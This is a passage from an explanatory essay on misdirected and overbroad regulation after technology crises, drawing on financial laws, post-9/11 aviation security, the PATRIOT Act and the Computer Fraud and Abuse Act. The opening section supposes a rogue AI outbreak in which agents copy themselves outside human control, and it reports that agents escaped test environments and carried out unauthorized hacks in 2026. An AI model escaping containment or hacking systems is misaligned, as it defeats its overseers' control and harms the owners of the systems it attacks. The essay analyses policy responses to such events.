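# Misdirected and overbroad policy responses to technology crises

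## What makes a response to a technology crisis misdirected or overbroad?

When a technology fails badly, or someone uses it to do serious harm, governments usually respond with new rules. Some rules change the conditions that made the harm possible. Others target what was most visible, such as the method of the last attack, a product named in the newspapers, or a group of users who are easy to find and fine. Researchers in law, security and finance have argued about this pattern since at least the 1990s, and it could recur with artificial intelligence. If AI systems slipped out of human control and did real damage, a government might ban the small AI programs that hobbyists run at home and leave alone the companies that train the most powerful models.

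An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A hobbyist agent is set up and run by an individual, often with open-source software. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and a few well-funded developers build them. Frontier scaling means training ever more capable models with more computing power, data and research. A model has open weights if its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. In a rogue AI outbreak, agents act, and possibly copy themselves, outside the control of whoever built or ran them.

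Governments have already restricted one popular agent, OpenClaw, which is open-source software for managing email, calendars and travel. Futurism's *China Alarmed by Spread of OpenClaw Agents* said practically anybody could use it to create an autonomous agent. In March 2026 China's central government warned state enterprises and agencies not to install it on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. At the same time, a district of Shenzhen was drafting subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for people who built OpenClaw applications. Some of the notices required only prior approval, as The Indian Express' *China warns state agencies, banks against installing apps running OpenClaw* reported, and private users were still queueing at installation events in Shanghai. The stated worry was that software with broad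 access to files could leak them or let attackers in, and a rule for government computers fits that worry fairly well. A general ban on hobbyists would reach much further, but it is only a possibility. After agents escaped their test environments and carried out unauthorized hacks in 2026, American lawmakers and lawyers debated how to hold frontier companies liable, as Johnson (2026) reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*.

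### Four tests

A measure is misdirected when it targets people, products or acts that contribute little to the risk. It is overbroad when it covers much harmless or useful conduct along with the harmful kind. A measure can be both. These faults can be identified by asking whether the measure addresses a cause of the risk, how much harmless conduct it covers, whether it ends when the need ends, and who bears the burden.

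Two American financial laws illustrate the questions. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at large companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after the global financial crisis. Romano (2014) criticizes both laws in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*.

A root-cause measure changes a condition without which the incident and others like it would not have happened, while a symptom-level measure targets the visible form of the last incident and leaves the underlying conditions in place. Romano criticizes Dodd-Frank for not addressing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored firms that back mortgages, although she places them at the center of the crisis. She grants that other parts of the act, such as new capital requirements for banks, had at least some connection to what went wrong. Her criticism depends on her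 account of the crisis being correct. Judging any response this way has the same weakness, because someone has to identify the cause, often while people still disagree about it.

Sarbanes-Oxley was also overbroad. It required outside auditors to vouch for a company's internal financial controls. Congress took the provision from a 1991 banking law and applied it to public companies of every size and type, and it took eight years to exempt even the smallest of them. Overbreadth is a worse problem for dual-use technologies, which have both harmful and legitimate uses, because harmful and harmless users may be running the same program. One way to narrow a rule for such technologies is to make it capability-based, so that it applies according to what a technology can do, regardless of its name or maker.

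A poor law can also last too long if it has no sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress took decades to repeal the separation of commercial and investment banking that it had imposed in 1933, despite wide agreement, Romano writes, that the rule had problems. She proposes a review after five or six years, with criteria written into the original statute, a panel of independent experts and a timetable that forces a vote. John Coffee, another law professor, objects that financial firms would capture the review, and that regulators soften bad provisions anyway. Romano replies that congressional hearings are more public than agency rulemaking and therefore harder to capture. Her evidence that sunset reviews work comes mostly from qualitative studies of American states that reviewed their agencies in the 1970s, so the case for them is little more than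 plausible.

Who pays for compliance also affects how long a regulation lasts. Large firms can spread the cost over more business than small ones can, and once they have paid it they have little reason to lobby for repeal. *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, as saying that burdensome regulation sometimes "acts as a bit of a moat around our business." Hobbyists have no such protection and no compliance department, which makes them easy to regulate whether or not they are dangerous.

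### How much harm a control can remove

A simple formula puts numbers on the question about causes:

reduction in harm = s × c × (1 − d)

Here s is the share of the total harm that passes through the controlled channel, c is the share of the activity in that channel that the measure stops, and d is displacement, the share of the stopped activity that moves to another place, tool or method and does equal harm there.

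Suppose, with hypothetical numbers throughout, that a tenth of the harm from rogue agents comes through hobbyists (s = 0.1). A ban on hobbyist agents stops four fifths of that harm (c = 0.8), but half of what it stops continues elsewhere, perhaps on foreign servers or with renamed software (d = 0.5). Total harm then falls by 4%, since 0.1 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.04. Even with perfect enforcement and no displacement, it would fall by only 10%, because only a tenth of the harm comes through hobbyists. A control that stops a smaller share of the harm from a larger channel can reduce total harm more. For example, with s = 0.6, c = 0.3 and d = 0.2, total harm falls by 14.4%.

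c has to be measured in harm, not users. A ban probably stops law-abiding people first, and they probably do the least damage, so a government could shut down 80% of hobbyist agents and remove far less than 80% of the harm hobbyists cause. If the fear is of a single catastrophe, "harm" should mean expected harm, the size of the event multiplied by its probability. The formula also leaves out the burden a ban places on harmless users, so a measure can score well and still be overbroad.

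The hardest number to estimate is s, because it refers to future harm and the only evidence right after a crisis is the incident itself, in which all of the harm came through one channel. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They sort possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has yet thought of. An estimate of s based on the last incident draws only on the first group. They propose that teams write detailed scenarios of disasters that have not occurred, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probabilities and losses.

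### Why lawmakers reach for the visible target

People tend to judge an event likely if examples of it come easily to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how it can shape the beliefs of a whole public. After a striking event, some people say that the danger is grave. Others, who know little about it, take their word for it. Still others have doubts but keep quiet or join in to avoid disapproval. Each new statement makes the danger easier to recall and so more believable, which leads to more statements. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an availability cascade and the people who try to start one availability entrepreneurs. They find such people among activists and in business, government and the media. Companies that want limits on lawsuits, for example, publicize unusually large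 damages awards.

An outbreak that began on somebody's home computer would suit such a loop well, since it would come with a name, a face and software that viewers might have on their own laptops. A training run in a data center is much harder to picture. But a cascade can also form around a serious danger, and Kuran and Sunstein say these campaigns often do good by forcing attention to problems the public has long ignored. Their theory explains where attention goes, but whether the problem deserves that attention is a separate question.

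Strong emotion also distorts judgment. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that frightened people attend to how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. In his example, a person who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing $900 may simply be cautious, but is making a mistake if they would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of the same loss. Judgment also depends on how easily people can recall a risk. They rush to buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, and the proportion who hold it then declines steadily as the memory fades. Sunstein argues that regulation therefore controls small risks too much when they are easy to bring to mind, and large risks too little when they are not. Banning hobbyists without limiting scaling would be an example, if hobbyists are in fact the smaller risk.

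Sunstein allows that people might do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues think frontier AI is harder still, because analysts cannot even list the possible events. So it would be wrong to dismiss fear of an AI catastrophe as probability neglect. But the ease-of-recall problem still affects which part of the technology people fear.

Romano argues that members of Congress who want reelection have to be seen "doing something" in a crisis before anyone understands what happened. Advocates then offer proposals they had drafted for other problems, and Congress enacts them because they are ready. Romano says the main governance rules in Sarbanes-Oxley were enacted this way. A hobbyist ban could likewise become law without anyone judging it the best answer, if a draft already existed when the outbreak came.

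Romano's statistical evidence supports part of this. She took 25 important American banking statutes enacted between 1927 and 2010 and classed ten as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during a financial crisis or within two years of its end. Those ten contained more regulation than the others and were followed by more, although the effect was much weaker for one of the three crises. She measured the quantity of regulation, which is little guide to its quality, and she says herself that the extra rules are not necessarily ill-judged. It is also disputed how closely financial legislation follows crises. In *Financial Crises and Legislation* (2022), Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge ranked statutes by a citation-based measure of importance and found a strong crisis pattern for securities laws but a much weaker one for banking laws.

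Haste does not fully explain bad rules, and the best evidence comes from Romano's own work. International regulators negotiated the Basel II rules on bank capital from 1998 to 2004, with expert staff and little press attention. Romano concludes that the Basel rules still encouraged banks around the world to hold large amounts of mortgage assets, and so helped cause the crisis that followed.

### The case for visible measures

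Bruce Schneier, a security writer, coined the term security theater for measures that make people feel safer while doing little to make them safer, but he has defended some of these measures. Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, describes a maternity ward that fitted newborns with radio tags to prevent abduction. The United States had seen about 233 such abductions in 22 years, roughly one for every 375,000 births, so the tags could prevent very few. But they calmed the mothers at low cost, and Schneier thinks a measure like this makes sense when people feel less safe than they are. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, similarly argues that fear is itself a harm, and that a government should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits exceed the costs.

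The value of a hobbyist ban as reassurance depends on how much danger remains after the outbreak. If the outbreak was a fluke and little risk remains, a cheap, temporary restriction might do some good just by calming people. If the larger risk comes from frontier scaling, the same restriction would make the public feel safer than it is, which is the use of security theater that Schneier condemns.

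Some critics doubt that experts should decide which fears are mistakes. In *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that risk rules also endorse one contested cultural vision over another, and that cost-benefit analysis hides this. They have a point, at least about overbreadth, because how much a society loses when people may no longer tinker with agents at home depends partly on what it values, so an estimate of s can't settle the question.

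A more practical defense is that governments cannot wait for the inquiry to finish. Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) argued that the public will always demand a response to terrorism and politicians will always provide one, so critics had better offer something workable. Schneier had accepted a version of this argument in 2006, after police foiled a plot that reportedly involved liquid explosives. In an op-ed excerpted in Technology Liberation Front's *Schneier on Security Theater* (2006), he called the heavy airport restrictions prudent, "but only temporarily." Urgency justifies acting early, but it seems to justify a sunset clause just as strongly, since the government admits that it does not yet know the cause. It does not show that any particular precaution is safe, and Sunstein's *Precautions against What?* (2005) points out that precautions create hazards of their own. For instance,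 a ban on hobbyist agents might drive away the independent users who find and report faults.

Hindsight makes all of these judgments look easier than they were, which is a fair objection to the critics. Romano faults the Sarbanes-Oxley rules partly because they apparently did nothing to help banks survive the crisis of 2007 to 2009, a harsh standard for a law that Congress wrote in response to accounting fraud. She also argues that research available before the vote gave the rules little support, which legislators could have checked in 2002.

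## Did the measures taken after 9/11 fit the failures behind the attacks?

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. Within ten weeks Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's search and surveillance powers, and the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which put airport screening under a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

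Congress passed both laws long before anyone had established what went wrong. The 9/11 Commission, a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats, reported in July 2004, and its account of the failures is the best available standard for judging the measures.

### What went wrong

The hijackers carried small knives, box cutters and cans of Mace or pepper spray. All 19 got through the airport checkpoints, where the airlines' operations guide allowed blades under four inches long. Flight crews had learned a policy called the Common Strategy, which was to give hijackers what they asked for, land the plane, and leave the rest to the police or the military. It had worked well for decades because earlier hijackers mostly wanted asylum or the release of prisoners. Federal rules required crews to keep the cockpit door locked in flight, but crews did not always do it and regulators did not press them.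 The 9/11 Commission thought that even a reinforced door would have made little difference under this policy. In early 2001, a pilots' union official had said he would open any door to save a flight attendant's life.

Government agencies also failed to combine the information they had. Intelligence officers spotted two of the future hijackers in Malaysia in January 2000 but lost track of them in Bangkok. Nobody told the FBI that one of them had an American visa. By the day of the attacks, both men were on a State Department list of some 60,000 known and suspected terrorists. The Federal Aviation Administration did not use that list, and its own "no-fly" list had 12 names.

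The Commission declined to name a single decisive cause. It said nobody could know whether any one step would have defeated such flexible plotters. It doubted that watchlisting the two men would have been enough, because al-Qaeda had already adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. So no measure can strictly pass the root-cause test, which requires that the attack would not have happened without the condition the measure changes. It is more useful here to apply a looser test of whether a measure changed something the hijackers had relied on.

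### Each screening rule followed a plot

The aviation law required the TSA to screen every checked bag by the end of 2002. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) reports that airports screened only 5% of checked bags before the attacks. The September 11 hijackers carried their weapons into the cabin and brought down no plane with explosives, so their actions did not call for this rule. The rule did address an older danger, since a suitcase bomb had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988.

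The rules for passengers more closely followed each new plot. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami, and screeners began asking passengers to take off their shoes. In August 2006 British police arrested a group that planned to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. The TSA banned liquids from the cabin, then relaxed the ban within weeks to allow small containers. On Christmas Day 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb in his underwear on a flight to Detroit, and in 2010 the government began putting full-body scanners into airports at a cost of $1.2 billion a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had called a cost-benefit study of the scanners important, but Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, found no sign that anyone had done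 one.

Airport screening stopped none of these three plots. Passengers and crew subdued Reid and Abdulmutallab, neither of whom had boarded in the United States, and investigators caught the liquid bombers in London. In his June 2015 essay *Reassessing Airport Security*, Schneier sees this as the problem with measures that depend on guessing the next tactic. If screeners look for solids, attackers will switch to liquids, and if the government defends airports, they will bomb cinemas. This is called displacement, and terrorists who simply want to kill people have a practically unlimited supply of other targets.

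The TSA dropped the shoe rule in July 2025, more than 23 years after Reid's attempt. In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, Stewart and Mueller (2018) had already noted that many European countries never made passengers take off their shoes, and judged that removing them made no real difference to the risk.

### How much does the checkpoint add?

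Stewart, a civil engineer, and Mueller, a political scientist, based that judgment on a model of everything that might stop a terrorist organization from bringing down an airliner with a bomb carried by a passenger. The model has 18 layers. Twelve operate before boarding, four operate in the air, and the last two are the chance that the bomb is defective and the chance that the aircraft survives the blast. A plot succeeds only if it gets past every layer, so the probability of success is a product:

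P(success) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₈)

Each p is the chance that a given layer stops the plot if the plot reaches it. The model assumes that the layers work independently.

Of 1,000 hypothetical attempts by groups that nothing has deterred, about 305 would get past the layers before boarding, which include intelligence (15%), police and FBI work (25%) and the checkpoint (30%). Passengers, crew and armed officers on the plane would reduce that to about 213. Then 35% of the bombs would fail, leaving 139, and half of the aircraft would survive the explosion, leaving 69. The whole system would therefore disrupt 93.1% of attempts. Without the last two layers, which depend more on chemistry and aircraft design than on any security agency, the figure would be about 79%.

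If the checkpoint stopped nobody, the share of plots disrupted would fall only from 93.1% to 90.1%, so a screening workforce that costs $3.5 billion a year adds 3 percentage points. But the number of successful plots per 1,000 attempts would rise from 69 to 99, which means the checkpoint prevents about 30% of the plots that would otherwise succeed. Opponents and defenders of the TSA will each quote the figure that suits them. The 30% is probably more informative for a traveler because it measures the change in successful plots, but neither figure means much without an estimate of how often plots are attempted.

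The 30% is also Stewart and Mueller's own assumption. In a model of this form, adding a layer always reduces successful plots by exactly the share the modelers assumed it would stop. Stewart and Mueller had little data on disruption rates, so they translated verbal judgments into probabilities, such as 25% for "probably not". They cite much higher estimates for the checkpoint from other people. One pair of analysts expected it to catch about 50% of attackers, and a former chief risk officer of the TSA put the figure at 75% to 85%.

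Undercover tests in 2015 suggested a much lower number. Testers tried to take guns and bombs through checkpoints at many airports, and screeners missed 95% of them. Earlier tests also had high failure rates. Schneier lists 91% at Newark in 2006 and 75% at Los Angeles in 2007. Putting each of these estimates into the model, with everything else unchanged, gives the following results.

| Share of bombers stopped at the checkpoint | Overall disruption | Successful plots per 1,000 attempts |
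|---|---|---|
| 0% (no screening) | 90.1% | 99 |
| 5% (the 2015 undercover tests) | 90.6% | 94 |
| 30% (Stewart and Mueller) | 93.1% | 69 |
| 50% (other analysts) | 95.0% | 50 |
| 80% (former TSA risk officer) | 98.0% | 20 |

Stewart and Mueller call their result robust because the overall percentage changes little when the inputs do. The number of successful plots, shown in the right-hand column, varies much more, differing by a factor of nearly five between the undercover tests and the former official's estimate.

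The model probably also overstates how safe flying would be without checkpoints. It leaves out deterrence, so it counts only attackers who would try regardless, but airports with no screening would surely attract more of them. The independence assumption is also doubtful in one important respect, because screening forces a bomber to build something small enough to hide, which makes it more likely to fail. In one of Stewart and Mueller's own scenarios, a group tricks an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb. This evades the intelligence services and the police, and disruption falls to 88.6%. But the bomb then needs a timer or a pressure trigger, which makes it less reliable, and disruption rises back to 91.2%. Displacement still happens in such a case, but the substitute method is worse for the attacker than the original.

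Whether the checkpoint is worth its cost depends on how often attacks are attempted. Stewart and Mueller assume a 15% chance each year of an undeterred attempt, and a loss of $25 billion if it succeeds. Counting only the part of each budget that goes toward disrupting bombings, they find that checkpoint staff return about 15 cents per dollar. Undeterred attempts would have to occur about once a year for the benefits to match the costs. The checkpoint also fails their more cautious test, which accepts any measure that returns at least 33 cents per dollar.

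Schneier would cut screening back to its level before 9/11 and spend the money on intelligence and investigation. He argues that there must be very few attackers, because checkpoints have been weak for years and attackers have not exploited them. This is fairly persuasive, because the test results were public and anyone planning an attack could have read them. But Stewart and Mueller's figures support only part of his plan. Police and FBI work returns 69 cents on the dollar, but intelligence returns 12 cents, slightly less than the checkpoint screening he wants to cut. His best reply would be that intelligence also protects cinemas and trains, a benefit left out of a model that covers only airliner bombings.

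### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Two other measures were meant directly to prevent a repeat of the hijackings. The government required airlines to install reinforced cockpit doors by 2003 and expanded the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on flights, from 33 marshals to several thousand. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) compared the results with a similar model of hijackings.

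Reinforced cockpit doors cost airlines $300 million to $500 million over ten years, including extra fuel. Stewart and Mueller assume that a reinforced door stops 75% of the hijackers who reach it. Under their other assumptions, the remaining security layers, without marshals or armed pilots, would foil about 73% of hijackings with an ordinary door and about 93% with a reinforced one. Air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year, including the seats that airlines give up, and by most estimates fly on less than 5% of flights. Stewart and Mueller generously assume 10%, but the marshals still add less than one percentage point to the share of hijackings foiled. They would pay for themselves only if the country faced more than two otherwise successful attacks every year, each costing $50 billion.

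The comparison slightly understates the marshals' value, because the model adds them after the doors have already stopped most hijackers. With ordinary doors, they would add nearly 3 points, still far less than the doors add, and they cost many times as much per year. The 75% is also a judgment, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the ranking. The marshals are even less effective against bombs, returning 2 cents on the dollar in the 2018 paper.

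The cockpit doors also fit the Commission's diagnosis, provided that crews keep them shut. That required an end to the Common Strategy of cooperating with hijackers. Passengers on the fourth plane abandoned it themselves once they had heard about the other three. The change needed no statute and cost the government nothing. The doors and a policy of resistance work better together, because a shut door gives passengers time to act, and crews who expect a suicide attack have a reason not to open it.

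Reinforced cockpit doors are vulnerable when a pilot opens them to get a meal or use the toilet. A light secondary barrier would protect the cockpit at those times for about $13.5 million a year across the American fleet, and Stewart and Mueller estimate that it would be worthwhile if there were even one otherwise successful attack in 200 years. They also warned that a reinforced door can protect an attacker who is already inside. On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. At Stewart and Mueller's value of $6.5 million per life, those deaths amount to almost $1 billion, roughly two to three times what the doors cost American airlines in a decade. That is still much less than the $50 billion they assume another 9/11 would cost, so by their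 figures the doors remain a good bargain, though a more expensive one than the purchase price alone would indicate.

### Deaths on the roads

Driving is much more dangerous than flying, mile for mile, so anything that moves travelers from planes to cars will kill some of them. After September 11, people had reason to drive both because they feared another attack and because the new security procedures made flying slower and more irritating. Only the deaths of people who drove to avoid those procedures resulted from the security measures.

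Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon's *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (2009) attributes 327 additional driving deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in total, to travelers' response to the attacks, after allowing for weather, road conditions and existing trends. Another version of the paper gives 344 a month and about 2,170 in total. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005) reported that an early draft put the total at 1,200. Blalock told the newspaper that people either feared flying or disliked "the security hassles," and the paper's estimate does not separate the two.

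The increase in road deaths after 9/11 depended on the opportunity to drive as well as on fear. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) found that the increase varied widely between regions and followed the increase in driving. Being close to New York, where people showed the most stress, explained some of the variation, but the opportunity to drive, measured by miles of highway and cars per inhabitant, explained more.

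To isolate the effect of screening, Blalock and colleagues used the fact that airports began screening checked bags at different times in 2002. Nationwide fear should have reduced traffic at all airports, while the inconvenience of bag screening should have reduced it only at airports where screening had begun, and only among passengers starting their journey, since those changing planes did not go through it again. Bag screening reduced the number of originating passengers by about 6%, and by about 16% on short trips from the fifty busiest airports, where driving is an easy substitute. The number of connecting passengers on the same flights did not fall. The federal takeover of passenger checkpoints had little effect.

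The 6% drop meant 3.2 million fewer trips in the last quarter of 2002. Each trip involved an average of 2.7 boardings, and the earlier research suggested 15 more road deaths for every million boardings lost, which gives an estimate of about 129 deaths. The paper calls this estimate very rough. The figure of 15 comes from the period just after the attacks, when frightened travelers may have behaved differently from annoyed ones.

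Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, repeats a claim with a larger figure, that airport delays and costs cause 500 or more road deaths a year. This figure may come from multiplying the quarterly estimate of 129 by four, which gives 516. Blalock and colleagues gave no basis for this. Their data could not follow the effect beyond early 2003, and they expected travelers to return as airports made the process quicker. Even 129 deaths in a quarter is serious harm from a rule that did not address how the hijackers operated, though no one has measured how many bombings the rule prevented.

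### The PATRIOT Act and the "wall"

The final PATRIOT bill reached the House of Representatives on October 23, 2001, and the House passed it the next day. The Senate passed it on October 25, with one vote against, and President George W. Bush signed it on October 26, 45 days after the attacks. Few members of Congress can have read it closely. It included powers that investigators had wanted for years.

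Some provisions of the PATRIOT Act nevertheless addressed the poor sharing of information between intelligence officers and criminal investigators, a failure that the 9/11 Commission later documented. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a special court to approve surveillance of foreign agents inside the United States. Courts had interpreted FISA to require that the "primary purpose" of this surveillance be gathering foreign intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use it to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants. In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures for passing intelligence to prosecutors, and officials came to call the resulting barrier "the wall." The PATRIOT Act required only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, and it allowed intelligence officers and criminal investigators to consult each other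 and share material from wiretaps and grand juries.

This is the strongest defense of the act, and a good one, but the law had caused only part of the problem. According to the 9/11 Commission, the 1995 procedures required officials to share information with prosecutors, and the FBI and the Justice Department misread them almost at once. One office made itself the sole gatekeeper for this information, though the procedures gave it no such role. A senior FBI official warned agents that sharing too much could end their careers. Many agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could not share any intelligence with criminal investigators. Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed the 1995 memos in his testimony to the Commission, but a declassified staff study publicized by the Federation of American Scientists called that an erroneous oversimplification.

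Rewriting a rule can still help when people have misunderstood it, especially if fear of a judge or supervisor made them cautious. It does less for other obstacles, such as computer systems that could not search the FBI's own files. The agencies also had little reason to change because they faced no punishment for failing to share, and the 9/11 Commission (2004) recommended rewarding those that did. By 2004 officials were circulating almost every reported threat, and the Commission found that joint work had improved in some ways and worsened in others, partly because there was now so much to coordinate. Congress returned to the problem that year with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a director of national intelligence to oversee the agencies. The Center for Public Integrity treats the act as the follow-up to the missed connections before the attacks.

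### Powers that reached further

Other parts of the PATRIOT Act had little to do with the failures behind the attacks. Section 213 let investigators search a home or office and tell the owner afterwards. Some courts had already allowed these delayed-notice warrants, and the act made them available for any federal crime. Investigators have used them mainly in drug cases. In the court system's annual figures for the years around 2010, terrorism accounted for fewer than one request in a hundred. Section 213 was therefore overbroad as a counterterrorism measure. Its usefulness against drug dealers may justify it, but Congress adopted it as a response to terrorism and never had to defend it on those grounds.

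Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the government relied on it to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The public learned of the bulk collection in 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave to journalists.

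The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that exists because of a 9/11 Commission recommendation, reported on the phone records program in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Three of its five members also concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program, while the other two disagreed.

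Defenders argued that bulk records would have exposed one of the hijackers, who phoned a known al-Qaeda contact in Yemen from San Diego. The Board answered that the agencies already had enough information to find him but had failed to share it. The Commission similarly found that before the attacks the NSA could report on communications with suspected terrorist facilities in the Middle East, but did not seek warrants for calls between those places and the United States because it thought that was the FBI's job. Collecting everyone's phone records does not settle which agency should act on a suspicious call. The program was therefore misdirected as well as overbroad, at least when judged by the failures of 2001.

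In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which prohibited bulk collection under section 215. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those linked to a particular suspect. Even under this narrower system, companies sent the NSA records it had no right to receive, and the agency shut the system down in 2019.

### Did the sunset clauses work?

Congress had given 16 of the act's surveillance provisions a sunset date of December 31, 2005. Section 213, on delayed-notice warrants, had no sunset date. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in 2006. It set new sunset dates for the other two, section 215 and a provision for "roving" wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another, and extended them repeatedly. Congress had also added a power in 2004 to watch "lone wolf" suspects with no known link to a foreign group, and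 this came to share their deadline. All three provisions lapsed on March 15, 2020, when the Senate did not pass a renewal in time. A compromise collapsed that May after President Donald Trump threatened to veto it, and five years later Congress had still not revived the provisions.

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, would have expected most of this. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that government grows by a ratchet. In a crisis, the public demands action and officials take on new powers. Officials give up some of these powers when the crisis passes, but never all, because agencies and their clients have come to depend on them, courts have approved them, and people have grown used to a larger government. When the next crisis begins, government is already larger than it was before the last one.

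Higgs's theory allows for a partial retreat, so the 2020 lapse refutes only a cruder version in which powers never shrink. The law on business records went back to roughly what it had been before the PATRIOT Act, although the FBI could keep using the lapsed powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline. Two of the 16 original provisions ended, after more than 18 years, and 14 became permanent, which fits his argument better than his critics'. The two lapsed because of a standoff in which Trump and his allies were angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, not because a review had found them useless. By then the NSA had already closed the phone-records system that had caused most of the controversy.

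Still, a law can survive for good reasons. The 14 provisions that Congress made permanent included those that let intelligence officers and prosecutors share information, which fit the Commission's findings better than any other part of the act. Counting the surviving powers can't show whether Congress kept them because it had learned something or because emergency powers are hard to withdraw, so each power needs its own assessment.

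Deadlines seem to have helped most when new information arrived shortly before them. In 2011, when the bulk program was still secret, Congress extended section 215 for four years. By the time the section was due to expire in 2015, members had the Snowden documents, the Board's report and a federal appeals court ruling that the program was illegal, and the deadline forced them to vote on what to do about it. This gives some support to Romano's proposal to attach an expert review to each sunset, since the date alone had achieved little. The shoe rule had no expiry date, and the TSA eventually dropped it by choice.

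Section 702 of FISA, which Congress enacted in 2008, has followed a different course. It allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant for each target. This inevitably includes messages they exchange with Americans, which the FBI can later search. The Oversight Board judged the program valuable in July 2014, six months after its harsh verdict on the phone records program. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 an amendment requiring a warrant before agents searched for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. That year's renewal also widened the range of companies that must cooperate, an expansion in the direction Higgs predicts. But it lasted only two years, the shortest of the three, so the section came up for renewal again in April 2026. Collection can continue after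 the statute expires, until the surveillance court's most recent yearly approval runs out.

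## How did a law against computer break-ins come to cover ordinary computer use?

The PATRIOT Act also widened an older law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking. Congress wrote it in the 1980s to punish people who broke into government and bank computers. By 2010 prosecutors had used it against a woman who helped set up a false profile on a social network, and some courts were applying it to employees who used office computers for improper purposes, a reading the Supreme Court rejected in 2021. AI agents have since raised a different problem, because the CFAA depends on what a person intended, and an agent can break into a computer without anyone intending it.

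### A film and some young men in Milwaukee

In *WarGames*, which opened in American cinemas in June 1983, a teenager uses a home computer and a modem to reach a military system and almost starts a nuclear war. That summer the FBI traced real intrusions to young men in Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s, after the local area code. They had broken into dozens of computers, including machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and at a cancer hospital in New York, often by typing a default password that nobody had changed. No federal offense fit what they did, and two of them eventually pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls. In September a House subcommittee watched a clip of the film and then heard from one of the group, 17-year-old Neal Patrick.

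Senator Abraham Ribicoff proposed a federal computer-crime law in 1977, but Congress did not pass it. *WarGames* and the 414s pushed Congress to act, and it passed its first such law in October 1984. A House committee report described the film as a realistic picture of what a home computer could do. The 1984 statute was narrower than Ribicoff's bill. It covered classified information, financial and credit records, and the federal government's own computers. The CFAA followed in 1986 and added fraud, damage to data and trafficking in passwords, but it still applied mainly to computers used by the government or by banks, or to crimes that involved computers in more than one state. Most of the later problems came from loose wording and from amendments that drew far less attention than the film.

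### "Exceeds authorized access" and "protected computer"

The Act punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" and people who exceed authorized access, which means using permitted access to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter." An outsider who guesses a password plainly falls under the first phrase. The second, which Congress wrote for insiders, is harder to apply. A clerk may be entitled to open a customer's file to do her job but not to satisfy her curiosity. If entitlement depends on purpose, an employer or website owner who sets the rules for using a computer also decides what counts as a federal crime.

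The other phrase determined which computers the Act covered. In 1996 Congress replaced its earlier list with "protected computer," a term that included any computer used in interstate commerce or communication. It also extended the offense of obtaining information to information of any kind. The PATRIOT Act added computers abroad in 2001. In 2008 Congress dropped a requirement that the offender communicate across state lines and extended the definition to any computer "affecting" interstate commerce. In practice the Act now covers any device connected to the internet, including phones.

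In 1994, Congress also allowed private lawsuits under the Act. Companies used them against departing employees and competitors, so judges often interpreted a criminal statute while deciding commercial disputes.

### Four cases

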